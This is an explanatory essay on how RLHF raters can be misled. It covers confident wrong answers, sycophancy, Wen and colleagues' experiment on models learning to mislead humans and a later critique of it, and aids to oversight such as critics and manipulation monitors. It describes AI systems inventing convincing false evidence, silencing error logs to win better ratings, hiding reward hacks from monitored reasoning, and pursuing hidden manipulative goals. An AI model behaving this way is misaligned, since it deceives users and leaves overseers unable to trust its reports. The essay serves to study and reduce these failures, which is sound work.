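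A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes picked a response at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one. A few such raters would do limited harm in a large dataset.

Raters who use AI could do more harm, because people who consult the same chatbot will tend to repeat its mistakes. Three such raters would effectively provide one opinion. They would also agree unusually often on shared test questions, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign of careful work.

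## When clear answers mislead the people rating them

Even without consulting a chatbot, raters can make the same mistake when an answer reads well and its error is hard to see. People have to understand an answer before they can judge it, so coherent writing is necessary, but it doesn't make the answer true. Raters can easily reject a garbled wrong answer, but if they miss the error in a well-written one, they may well choose that answer because it is longer than the right one, is worded more confidently, or agrees with what they already believe.

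### How many errors a rater has to catch

Suppose a rater compares a correct but hesitant answer with a confident wrong one, like the two answers about Reno and Los Angeles. The rater spots the error with probability d, and then always picks the correct answer. A rater who misses the error picks the confident answer 70% of the time. The correct answer's chance of winning is:

P(correct answer wins) = d + 0.3(1 − d) = 0.3 + 0.7d

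The correct answer wins more than half of comparisons only if d, the chance that a rater spots the error, is greater than 2/7, or about 0.29. If raters spot the error one time in ten, the correct answer wins 37% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer about half a point higher. If they spot it half the time, and the answers are just as easy to read as before, the correct answer wins 65% and scores about 0.6 points higher.

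The threshold rises when the mistake is more appealing. If raters who miss the error pick the wrong answer with probability q, then d, the chance that they catch it, has to exceed 1 − 1/(2q). That is 17% when q is 60% and 44% when q is 90%. The threshold never goes above 50%, so raters who catch most errors of a given kind will train the policy to avoid them, however persuasive the ones they miss are. But d varies with the subject. Raters who catch 80% of arithmetic slips and 10% of errors about tax law could teach a policy to do arithmetic accurately but give answers about tax that only sound right.

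Training can also lower d. The policy gets more reward for mistakes that raters miss than for mistakes they catch, so the mistakes that remain tend to be hard to spot. If d falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the correct answer's share of wins falls from 58% to 44%, and the ratings then train the policy towards the wrong answer even though the same raters are working just as carefully.

### Length and confidence

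Length is easy to measure, so researchers can estimate how much it matters. Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit its effect by keeping only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. Even so, length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7B model trained on feedback and the supervised model of the same size. Some of that third is legitimate, because longer summaries can cover more. Raters gave the feedback models higher marks for coverage, accuracy and coherence, with the biggest improvement in coverage. The team admitted that deciding how much extra coverage justifies an extra sentence is arbitrary.

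In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. People preferred the more assertive outputs, and the tone also distorted their judgement of which outputs contained errors. A confident tone may therefore both raise q and lower d. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

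Raters are especially likely to reject an honest answer when it contains nothing useful. In an experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 273 of 400 people (68%) preferred a false response to a true but uninformative one. Participants then judged whether specific sentences from their chosen response were true. Of those who had chosen the false response, 85% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Most could evidently assess a claim when asked, but they didn't choose the response they preferred based on whether it was true.

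Telling raters to value honesty may not be enough. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only helpful and honest responses. The raters still often preferred responses with dead links, although a dead link is about the easiest falsehood to expose. The researchers hadn't expected raters to do much fact-checking, but they thought the instruction probably explained why their models became somewhat more honest.

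The reward model trained on these choices had a similar weakness. It picked the better response in 86% of a separate set of test comparisons, but in its three most confident mistakes it preferred a polished, misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the user asked how US presidential elections work. One response apologised for not knowing and suggested a Google search. The other, which the reward model strongly preferred, claimed to draw on a government website and said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of them. There are actually 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270.

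Bai's team wrote that example by hand. It probably differed from the model-written text in the training data, which may be why the reward model scored it so inaccurately. The example shows that a reward model can fail in this way, but not how often raters do.

### Agreement with the user

A third cue is whether the answer tells people what they want to hear. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in the helpfulness comparisons Bai's team had collected. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from those features.

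The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52B reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped a response win, so training a policy on this data would encourage flattery mainly when the truth is unwelcome or hard to check.

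An effect of 6 points would be hard to notice in one rater's work, but a reward model can learn it easily from tens of thousands of comparisons. Bai's raters had also written the prompts, so a response that agreed with the user agreed with the person rating it. This probably made the cue stronger than it would be for raters who judge other people's conversations.

Sharma's team also tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it and less when the user said they disliked it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer and asked if it was sure. These models are now old, and the tests alone can't show that ratings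 caused the behaviour. When the researchers optimised responses against the reward model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users give a thumbs-up when they enjoy an answer to their own question, so flattery is even more likely to earn a good rating from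 them than from a paid rater.

### An experiment with convincing wrong answers

These studies show that raters favour certain cues, but they don't show whether training on ratings makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers to tasks with known solutions, both before and after the model was trained with RLHF.

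The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A 7B version of Llama 2 had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The team trained it with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' responses.

The second task used APPS, a collection of hard programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. There were too few human judgements of such programs to train a reward model. People in a pilot study checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests of their own, so Wen's team rewarded a 7B coding model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63). The correlation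 between programs' actual correctness and people's verdicts was only 0.49.

The team then hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage. They earned twice as much for a correct verdict. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the original or the trained model, and no one saw the same question twice.

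In all three experiments, people approved more answers after RLHF, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Each pair of figures in the table gives the results before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved | Mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
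| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first experiment, readers ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. For wrong answers, the team compared only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the increase. People didn't try less hard either. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote more varied tests. Between 71% and 90% of participants, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes when judging the trained model's output.

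The original model's wrong arguments often had obvious flaws, for example starting in favour of one answer and ending in favour of the other. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. When asked about the effect of open-access publishing on academic journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a reader approved the answer because of the statistics.

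The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, so people gave up on following the logic and relied on running tests. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test a person wrote. The trained model's program passed all of the person's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

When Wen's team instead trained models on actual correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The misleading answers therefore seem to come from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

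The team tested only two kinds of task and asked only whether each answer was right or wrong. People with more time or skill might have done better.

### What a later check found

The bigger doubts concern how the team trained its models. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on the experiment but ended up questioning it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that a setting in the training code limited the text to 482 tokens, so the policy received only the first part of each passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the passage.

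The policy therefore could not work out most answers, and the reward model could not separate right answers from wrong ones. When Chandna's team repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the policy ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen's team published chose B for 88.5% of questions.

Chandna's team then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but returned to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so some of the original result depended on the older model or on other details of the set-up.

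The original study's first author defended withholding the passage from the reward model, arguing that human judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna's team replied that those judges had other help in working out who was right, and that the paper never mentioned withholding the passage.

Both results fit the threshold in the first example. A reward model without the passage can catch only the errors that show in the argument itself, so d is close to zero for the rest, and training favours whatever sounds convincing. With the passage available, d was apparently high enough for training to favour correct answers. The original experiment is good evidence that people under time pressure accept well-argued mistakes, because the readers were fooled even though they had the passage. It is weaker evidence that RLHF as companies practise it produces such mistakes,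 and it probably exaggerates the size of the effect.

The check also had gaps. It covered one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study, so no one knows whether the 28% of answers that the improved policy still got wrong had become more convincing. The programming result has had less scrutiny. Around a third of the problem descriptions were cut short in training, and a 384-token limit on the model's programs may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. Chandna's team would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of that result. They also accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive for misleading answers, and that models in real products have misled people as a result, but they attribute those cases to feedback from users rather than paid raters.

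### When raters see only part of what happened

Some errors are invisible however long a rater looks, because the evidence is somewhere else. The robot that held its gripper between the camera and the object earned good ratings this way. Suppose a policy's work has an average true value V, and that raters, judging from what they can see, overestimate it by O on average in some cases and underestimate it by U in others. Then:

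average rating = V + O − U

If training raises the average rating while the true value falls, O must have risen or U must have fallen. In a 2024 analysis of this problem in RLHF, Leon Lang and colleagues call the rise in O deceptive inflation, because the policy makes its work look better than it is. They call the fall in U overjustification, where the policy gives up real value to convince raters that it did well.

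Suppose an AI agent installs software and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 points and a failure 0, and the rater sees only a log of what the agent did. If the log shows error messages, ratings average 5, which is correct. If the agent learns to switch the messages off, every log looks clean and a trusting rater gives 10 each time. But users now discover failures late, which might lower the value of a failure to -2 and the true average to 4. The average rating has doubled, and O has risen from 0 to 6.

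A second agent always succeeds but leaves a short log, so a cautious rater gives its work a 7 when it is worth 10. The agent learns to print pages of output that prove each step worked. The clutter lowers the work's true value to 9, but the rater is now convinced and gives it a 9. Training on ratings has made the agent slightly worse, even though it never lied.

Collecting more ratings of the same logs would not help with either agent. Developers could correct some of the error if they knew exactly what raters saw and what raters assumed about the rest. But if a success and a failure produce identical logs, no analysis of the ratings can tell them apart, and someone has to check the computer to see what happened.

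The same thing can happen when no person is rating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyzes a small training run, separate from any production model. The run penalized reward hacks, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly, but the penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacks became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

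If the total number of hacks grew in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as an example of why Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Raters apply much the same pressure when they mark down a model for admitting a mistake but can't see the mistakes it leaves out.

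### What reduces these errors

Length is the simplest cue to correct for. Developers can add a term for it to the formula that predicts raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γ(L_A − L_B))))

Here L is an answer's length and γ is the weight raters give to length. Training estimates γ along with the scores. The developers then leave out the length term when they use the scores to train the policy. This removes the average effect of length, including any part that raters had good reason to reward. In Stiennon's project, most of the feedback models' advantage remained after correcting for length.

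Confidence is harder to measure, but developers can balance it by rewriting answers. Suppose that in half of the comparisons the correct answer is the confident one. A rater who misses the error then picks the correct answer 70% of the time in those comparisons and 30% of the time in the others, which averages out at 50%. Overall, the correct answer wins with probability:

d + 0.5(1 − d) = 0.5 + d/2

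This is above 50% whenever raters catch any errors at all, so the threshold of 0.29 disappears. The reward model will still learn that people like confidence, but no longer that they like mistakes. However, the preference for correct answers is weaker. If raters catch one error in ten, the correct answer wins 55% of the time, and a preference that slight takes hundreds of comparisons to detect.

Rewriting can also show whether a cue affects raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving people equivalent items in different wording to see if their answers change. If a rater picks Los Angeles when that answer sounds confident, but picks Reno when the tones are swapped, they are rating the tone.

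Instructions and extra effort have had mixed results. Bai's team gave all raters its instruction about lying, so the instruction's effect can't be separated from that of everything else in the project. The people in *Fool Me, Fool Me* judged specific claims well once they had to, which is a reason to have raters check a few claims before they choose. But Wen's programmers could run the code, stood to earn a bonus for being right and tried slightly harder after the policy was trained, and their error rate still rose by 14 points. Checks that the policy has learned to pass offer little protection. Another approach is to give raters AI-written critiques that point out possible errors.

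The largest measured gains came from giving the training process better access to the truth. Chandna's team restored the full passages, and Wen's team rewarded real correctness, although that requires answers that someone has already checked or that a program can test.

An option that takes less work is to change which responses the reward model scores highly. Sharma's team generated several responses to each question, placed a short dialogue before each response in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, and kept the response that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. These responses were more truthful than those the same reward model chose without the dialogue. The reward model had apparently learned something about truthfulness from its training data, but gave it too little weight when the user hadn't asked for it.

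Catching misleading answers after training may be harder. Wen's team tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether its output is faulty. Such probes had been almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it when given a trigger. On programs from Wen's RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing.

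## Is judging an answer easier than producing it?

The remedies that worked best in those experiments depended on a person or a test that could recognise a correct answer. Recognising a correct answer is often easier than producing one, and when it is, people can use RLHF to train a model to do things they can't do themselves. If recognising the answer is no easier, ratings stop being useful at about the point where the model becomes as good as its raters.

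In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." By "easier" they meant that judging might take less labour, less effort or fewer insights.

### Why judging can be easier

A person who teaches by demonstration has to know roughly the best way to do the task, and the pupil rarely ends up much better than the teacher. Rating outcomes doesn't require knowing which actions led to them, because the training algorithm determines that. The raters in Christiano's backflip experiment only had to recognise a good flip, not specify how hard each of the robot's joints should push at each moment. Training the robot on their choices produced a better backflip than using the researchers' hand-written formula.

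The assumption is about outcomes, which matters because an outcome can be easier to judge than the individual actions that led to it. Leike and colleagues point out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, once made a move that no human would have recommended but that turned the game in its favour. A rater would probably have marked that move down if shown it alone, but could hardly have misjudged the finished game, because the final position shows who won.

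Leike's team acknowledged that yes-or-no questions are an exception. When there are only two possible answers, judging one takes the same knowledge as giving one. To rate "Reno" as the answer to whether Reno or Los Angeles is further west, a rater has to know which city is. The team thought that asking for an explanation would make judging easier again. An answer that puts Reno at 119.8° west and Los Angeles at 118.2° gives the rater two numbers to look up. But the wrong answer in the earlier example also came with an explanation, about the Pacific coast, which made it more convincing. An explanation makes judging easier if the rater can check it and does.

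### The case against a general rule

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a counterexample to the idea that judging an answer is always easier than producing it. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word. But no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop, so checking someone else's program can be impossible. One commenter gives the example of a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one.

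Wentworth thinks people's intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing it comes from problems such as solving equations or guessing passwords. These belong to a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy it is to check a solution. He says it isn't very impressive that checking is easier among problems chosen for being easy to check.

A commenter replied that people rarely have to judge the hard cases. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Someone who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for one that obviously will. A rater could do the same by marking down any output that is too hard to check, which would train the model to produce work that people can follow.

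Wentworth answered that this breaks down when the producer is looking for cases that fool the checker. RLHF can amount to such a search without anyone intending it, because the policy gets more reward for mistakes that raters miss than for ones they catch. Sending work back helps only when the rater knows there is something to doubt. In Wen's experiment, people had no reason to send back a faulty program that passed all their own tests.

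The two sides also disagree about what everyday checking shows. Reviewing a research paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators can often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the fraudster's effort. Wentworth says this is true only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. The commenter accepts that for fraud but argues that a reasonable chance of catching a problem is enough for handing work to AI. The earlier example supports the commenter on training with ratings, since the correct answer won most comparisons once raters caught 29% of errors. That is less reassuring when a single missed error could be disastrous, as it can be in software security. Confirming a reported security flaw is usually much easier than establishing that a program has none.

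In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth extends the argument to ordinary shopping. He believes that if he researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or fridge, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to correct them. In much the same way, a reward model fails to capture qualities that raters can't see. One commenter reported that learning more about popular products had instead mostly revealed good features they hadn't known about. Wentworth considers his claim testable, but testing it would require researching many products in depth, and without that work both views rest mostly on personal impressions.

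### Christiano's argument about timing

Wentworth says Christiano believes checking is generally easy, and thinks that belief is almost certainly wrong. Christiano is more cautious in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He gives the difficulty of evaluating consequences as one reason to expect problems with simple versions of RLHF, and says these versions could prove totally unworkable.

His disagreement with the pessimists is largely about when this happens. He writes that almost all the arguments for failure apply only after AI passes human level, and it isn't clear how far after. If failure starts well beyond that point, better feedback could work for modestly superhuman systems, which would make it easier to work on the remaining, harder problems.

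It is hard to say when a model reaches human level, though, because a model can give answers that a particular rater can't check in the time allowed while being far less capable than that rater overall. Wen's 7B models were much weaker than the people they misled, and raters with more time or better qualifications might have caught many of the errors. Christiano's argument concerns a harder problem, in which even the best available raters would miss the error, and Wen's experiment provides little evidence about how soon that will happen.

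### What a rater would need

How hard an output is to judge depends on the task, and often on which quality of the output matters. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a team of engineers needs years to write a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. A person can choose at a glance between a version of the site that shows people's photos and one that shows an error message.

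Fact-checking an essay takes effort but may need no special knowledge. Wei points out that it can take longer than writing the essay. Suppose an essay contains 40 factual statements, two of them false, and each takes three minutes to look up. Checking them all takes two hours. A rater who checks five at random spends 15 minutes, and the chance of finding at least one false statement is:

1 − (35/40) × (34/39) ≈ 0.24

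If the competing essay is accurate but less appealing, as in the Reno example, this falls short of the 29% needed for the accurate essay to win most comparisons. Checking six statements gives 28% and checking seven gives 32%, so raters would need to check seven, which would take about 21 minutes per essay.

Some errors take expertise to see. Suppose two versions of a website's login page both accept correct passwords and reject wrong ones, but one inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. A security engineer reading the code would see that a visitor could get in without a password by typing database code instead of a name. A layperson could test both pages all afternoon without noticing a difference, so giving that rater more time wouldn't help.

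With other tasks, even an expert has to wait for the results. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Suppose 2% of people on an ordinary diet have a heart attack within five years, and a better diet would reduce this to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need to follow about 10,800 people on each diet for five years. A cardiologist asked to choose between the diets today would probably do better than a layperson, but would still be making a prediction.

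Sometimes nobody has the knowledge needed to judge an answer. Wentworth imagines an AI system handing him a mathematical proof that a particular fridge is the best for him according to his long-term values. He says he couldn't tell whether the proof made correct assumptions about those values, because he doesn't understand them well enough. An expert on fridges couldn't tell him either. Even years of using the fridge wouldn't show him whether it was the best, because he wouldn't know how he would have felt about the others.

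Preparation can make judging easier. Wei notes that checking the answer to a competition maths problem is trivial with an answer key. He expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, so the work left for people to rate would increasingly be hard to judge.

### Experts judging strong models

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, offers one test of how experts compare with the models they judge. Physicians wrote criteria for good answers to health questions. Physicians also wrote answers, sometimes starting from answers by OpenAI's models. They could improve on the answers of the company's 2024 models, but generally not on those of its April 2025 models.

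An AI judge scored these answers against the physicians' criteria. The result partly supports Leike's assumption, because physicians could describe a good answer even when they could no longer improve on the model's. But the judge can't penalise an error that the criteria don't cover, and a long answer has more chances to meet them.

Academic reviewing is a harder case because a useful review has to identify problems that the paper's authors missed. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI and human reviews of 124 unpublished papers. The 134 human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service developed at Harvard that pays outside specialists to read a draft and write detailed, constructive feedback. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the human review they received as high or very high quality.

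Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers under two conditions. In one, it had only the paper and the instructions given to the human reviewers. In the other, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5, from a different developer, then compared the AI and human reviews. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

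Claude's reviews won 132 of 134 comparisons when it had the special prompt and web search, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI model (Turner, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, 2026). They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. If those judgements were independent, the editors' true preference rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

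The editors had not read the papers. Suppose a review of a study of exam results complains that the analysis treats pupils at the same school as unrelated. This criticism sounds specific and useful, but it is wrong if the paper deals with the problem elsewhere, and an editor who sees only the reviews cannot tell. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports other commentators' concern that the editors may also have lacked expertise in the papers' subjects.

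GPT-5.5 also made its overall rankings from the reviews alone. When the researchers later gave it the full papers, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs. The AI reviews also still ranked higher when the researchers compared reviews of similar length or rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, so length and polish alone probably don't explain the result.

These preferences show that the AI reviews seemed more useful, not that their criticisms were correct. A separate audit of claims in the human reviews and in the AI reviews written without web access gives better evidence of correctness. It found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims (5.5%) and 152 in 956 assessments of the human reviewers' claims (15.9%). The audit counted a claim as wrong only if the reviewed paper contained evidence against it, so it could miss errors that only outside knowledge would expose.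 It also didn't measure whether a review had overlooked the paper's most serious flaw. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

AI's advantage looks smaller in a Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) study that asked scientists to judge each criticism separately. Using human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, the scientists rated whether each criticism was correct, important and well supported. On a combined measure of all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Judged on the full review, however, it matched or beat that reviewer on only 48.6% of papers. GPT-5.2 is an older model than Claude Opus 4.8, and it was compared with the best of several human reviewers, so the method of judging can't explain all of the difference from King and Worthington's results.

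Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. Lv's experts agreed on roughly 70% of pairs of long research reports, about as often as Stiennon's trained raters agreed on pairs of short Reddit summaries.

GPT-2's raters had trouble because most of its summaries were poor. Specialists can read a current model's review of a scientific paper easily enough, so how much the model can learn from their ratings depends mainly on their knowledge and time. The scientists in the Carnegie Mellon study spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes on each. Christiano's raters took four seconds per judgement of video clips, a pace at which 50,000 judgements take about 56 hours. At the scientists' pace, the same number would take about 7,900 hours, all from people qualified to assess research in the field.

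## Tools that help people judge harder work

Few developers can pay specialists for thousands of hours, so researchers have looked for ways to help people with less time or knowledge judge difficult work. An AI model can point out possible flaws, split the work into smaller parts, or debate another model in front of the rater. Developers can also train the model that does the work to write solutions that are easier to check.

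### How researchers test the aids

To test whether an aid works, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the raters don't. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching, which uses a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use the model to do or judge the task, with no help from the experts. The experts then score the results, or researchers check them against an answer key. If the aided non-experts do about as well as the experts, the same aid might also work on tasks that no expert can judge.

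In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind. People who chatted with an AI model about difficult questions scored higher than the model alone or people without it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. They suggested that some of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

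That rule can beat both the person and the model without anyone evaluating anything. Suppose each question has two options. A person knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 60%, and the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. The person who follows the rule scores:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.80

This person has not caught any mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

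Recchia and colleagues then ran a trial in which prior knowledge would help less. They gave 192 people questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions, and the model's first answer was right on three of them. People scored 55% on their own and 71% after questioning the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting all its first answers.

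In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's first answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model later gave the right answer itself. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies to several questions.

### Critiques

A critique points a rater to possible flaws in an output, which are usually easier to confirm than to find. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

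Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to computer code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and settings that made it find more real bugs also made it report more false ones. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer false bugs than it did alone. Still, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that although CriticGPT outperformed individual people, a person working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

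A critic can cancel out much of its benefit by inventing flaws. In the earlier example, raters compared a correct but hesitant answer with a confident wrong one, and the correct answer won 37% of comparisons if raters noticed the error 10% of the time. Suppose a critic points out the error in half the cases where raters would have missed it. If raters always believe the critic, they know about the error 55% of the time, and the correct answer wins about 69% of comparisons.

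Now suppose the critic also invents a flaw in the correct answer with probability f. Raters who have heard of a flaw in only one answer pick the other, and raters who have heard of a flaw in both toss a coin. The correct answer wins with probability:

0.685 − 0.41f

If the critic reports a nonexistent flaw in 30% of correct answers, the correct answer wins 56% of the time. If that false-flaw rate rises above 45%, the correct answer wins less than half the time, and the ratings again train the policy towards the mistake. Raters who check the criticisms before believing them would do better, but checking takes time.

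In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in a trial about manipulation, a different task with a similar trade-off. They had 120 people make decisions with an AI adviser, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. Some advisers had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. For some participants, a second, weaker model read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation.

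Advisers with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without warnings and 30.4% with them. The warnings also made people less likely to take good advice, by 8.6 percentage points on average. In the hiring task, the second model too often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation.

If every bad decision is equally harmful, the warnings do more good than harm only when more than about a fifth of advisers are manipulative (8.6 / (35 + 8.6) ≈ 0.2). The real threshold could be lower, because being manipulated may do more harm than ignoring a good suggestion, and because some of the caution was sensible. People who refused an honest adviser access to a folder often offered to share the specific files it needed. The same reasoning applies to critiques of a model's outputs. If nearly all the outputs are correct, a critic that invents flaws even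 fairly rarely can do more harm than good.

### Judging the work in parts

In its 2021 book-summary project, OpenAI split a long task into steps that people could rate, a method called decomposition. A model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. A rater could judge any step by reading only the text that went into it, without reading the whole book. About 5% of the finished summaries matched the quality of summaries written by people.

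Some errors can't be found by checking each part separately. Suppose chapter 3 of a detective novel mentions that the gardener is left-handed, and chapter 30 reveals that the killer is too. A good summary of chapter 3 could leave out that the gardener is left-handed, and a rater who has read only that chapter would have no reason to object. But the final summary then can't explain how the detective solved the case. If each of three rounds of summarising keeps a given detail 90% of the time, the detail reaches the final summary 73% of the time. If the model keeps or drops each detail independently, two details that matter only together both reach the final summary 53% of the time.

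Judging the parts of a work separately can also change which work ranks higher. In the Carnegie Mellon study, GPT-5.2 ranked above the top human reviewers on individual criticisms but not on whole reviews.

In their second trial, Recchia and colleagues tested whether smaller questions help people check an answer. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions in the same fields and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also got GPT-4's list of smaller questions to look into. For a question about translating a sentence into Lojban, the list suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two words that differed between the options.

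People with the list got 73% right and people without it got 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by just accepting GPT-4's answers. Still, whenever GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought at least one of its suggested questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer, although they often thought this of fewer than half the questions on the list. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong.

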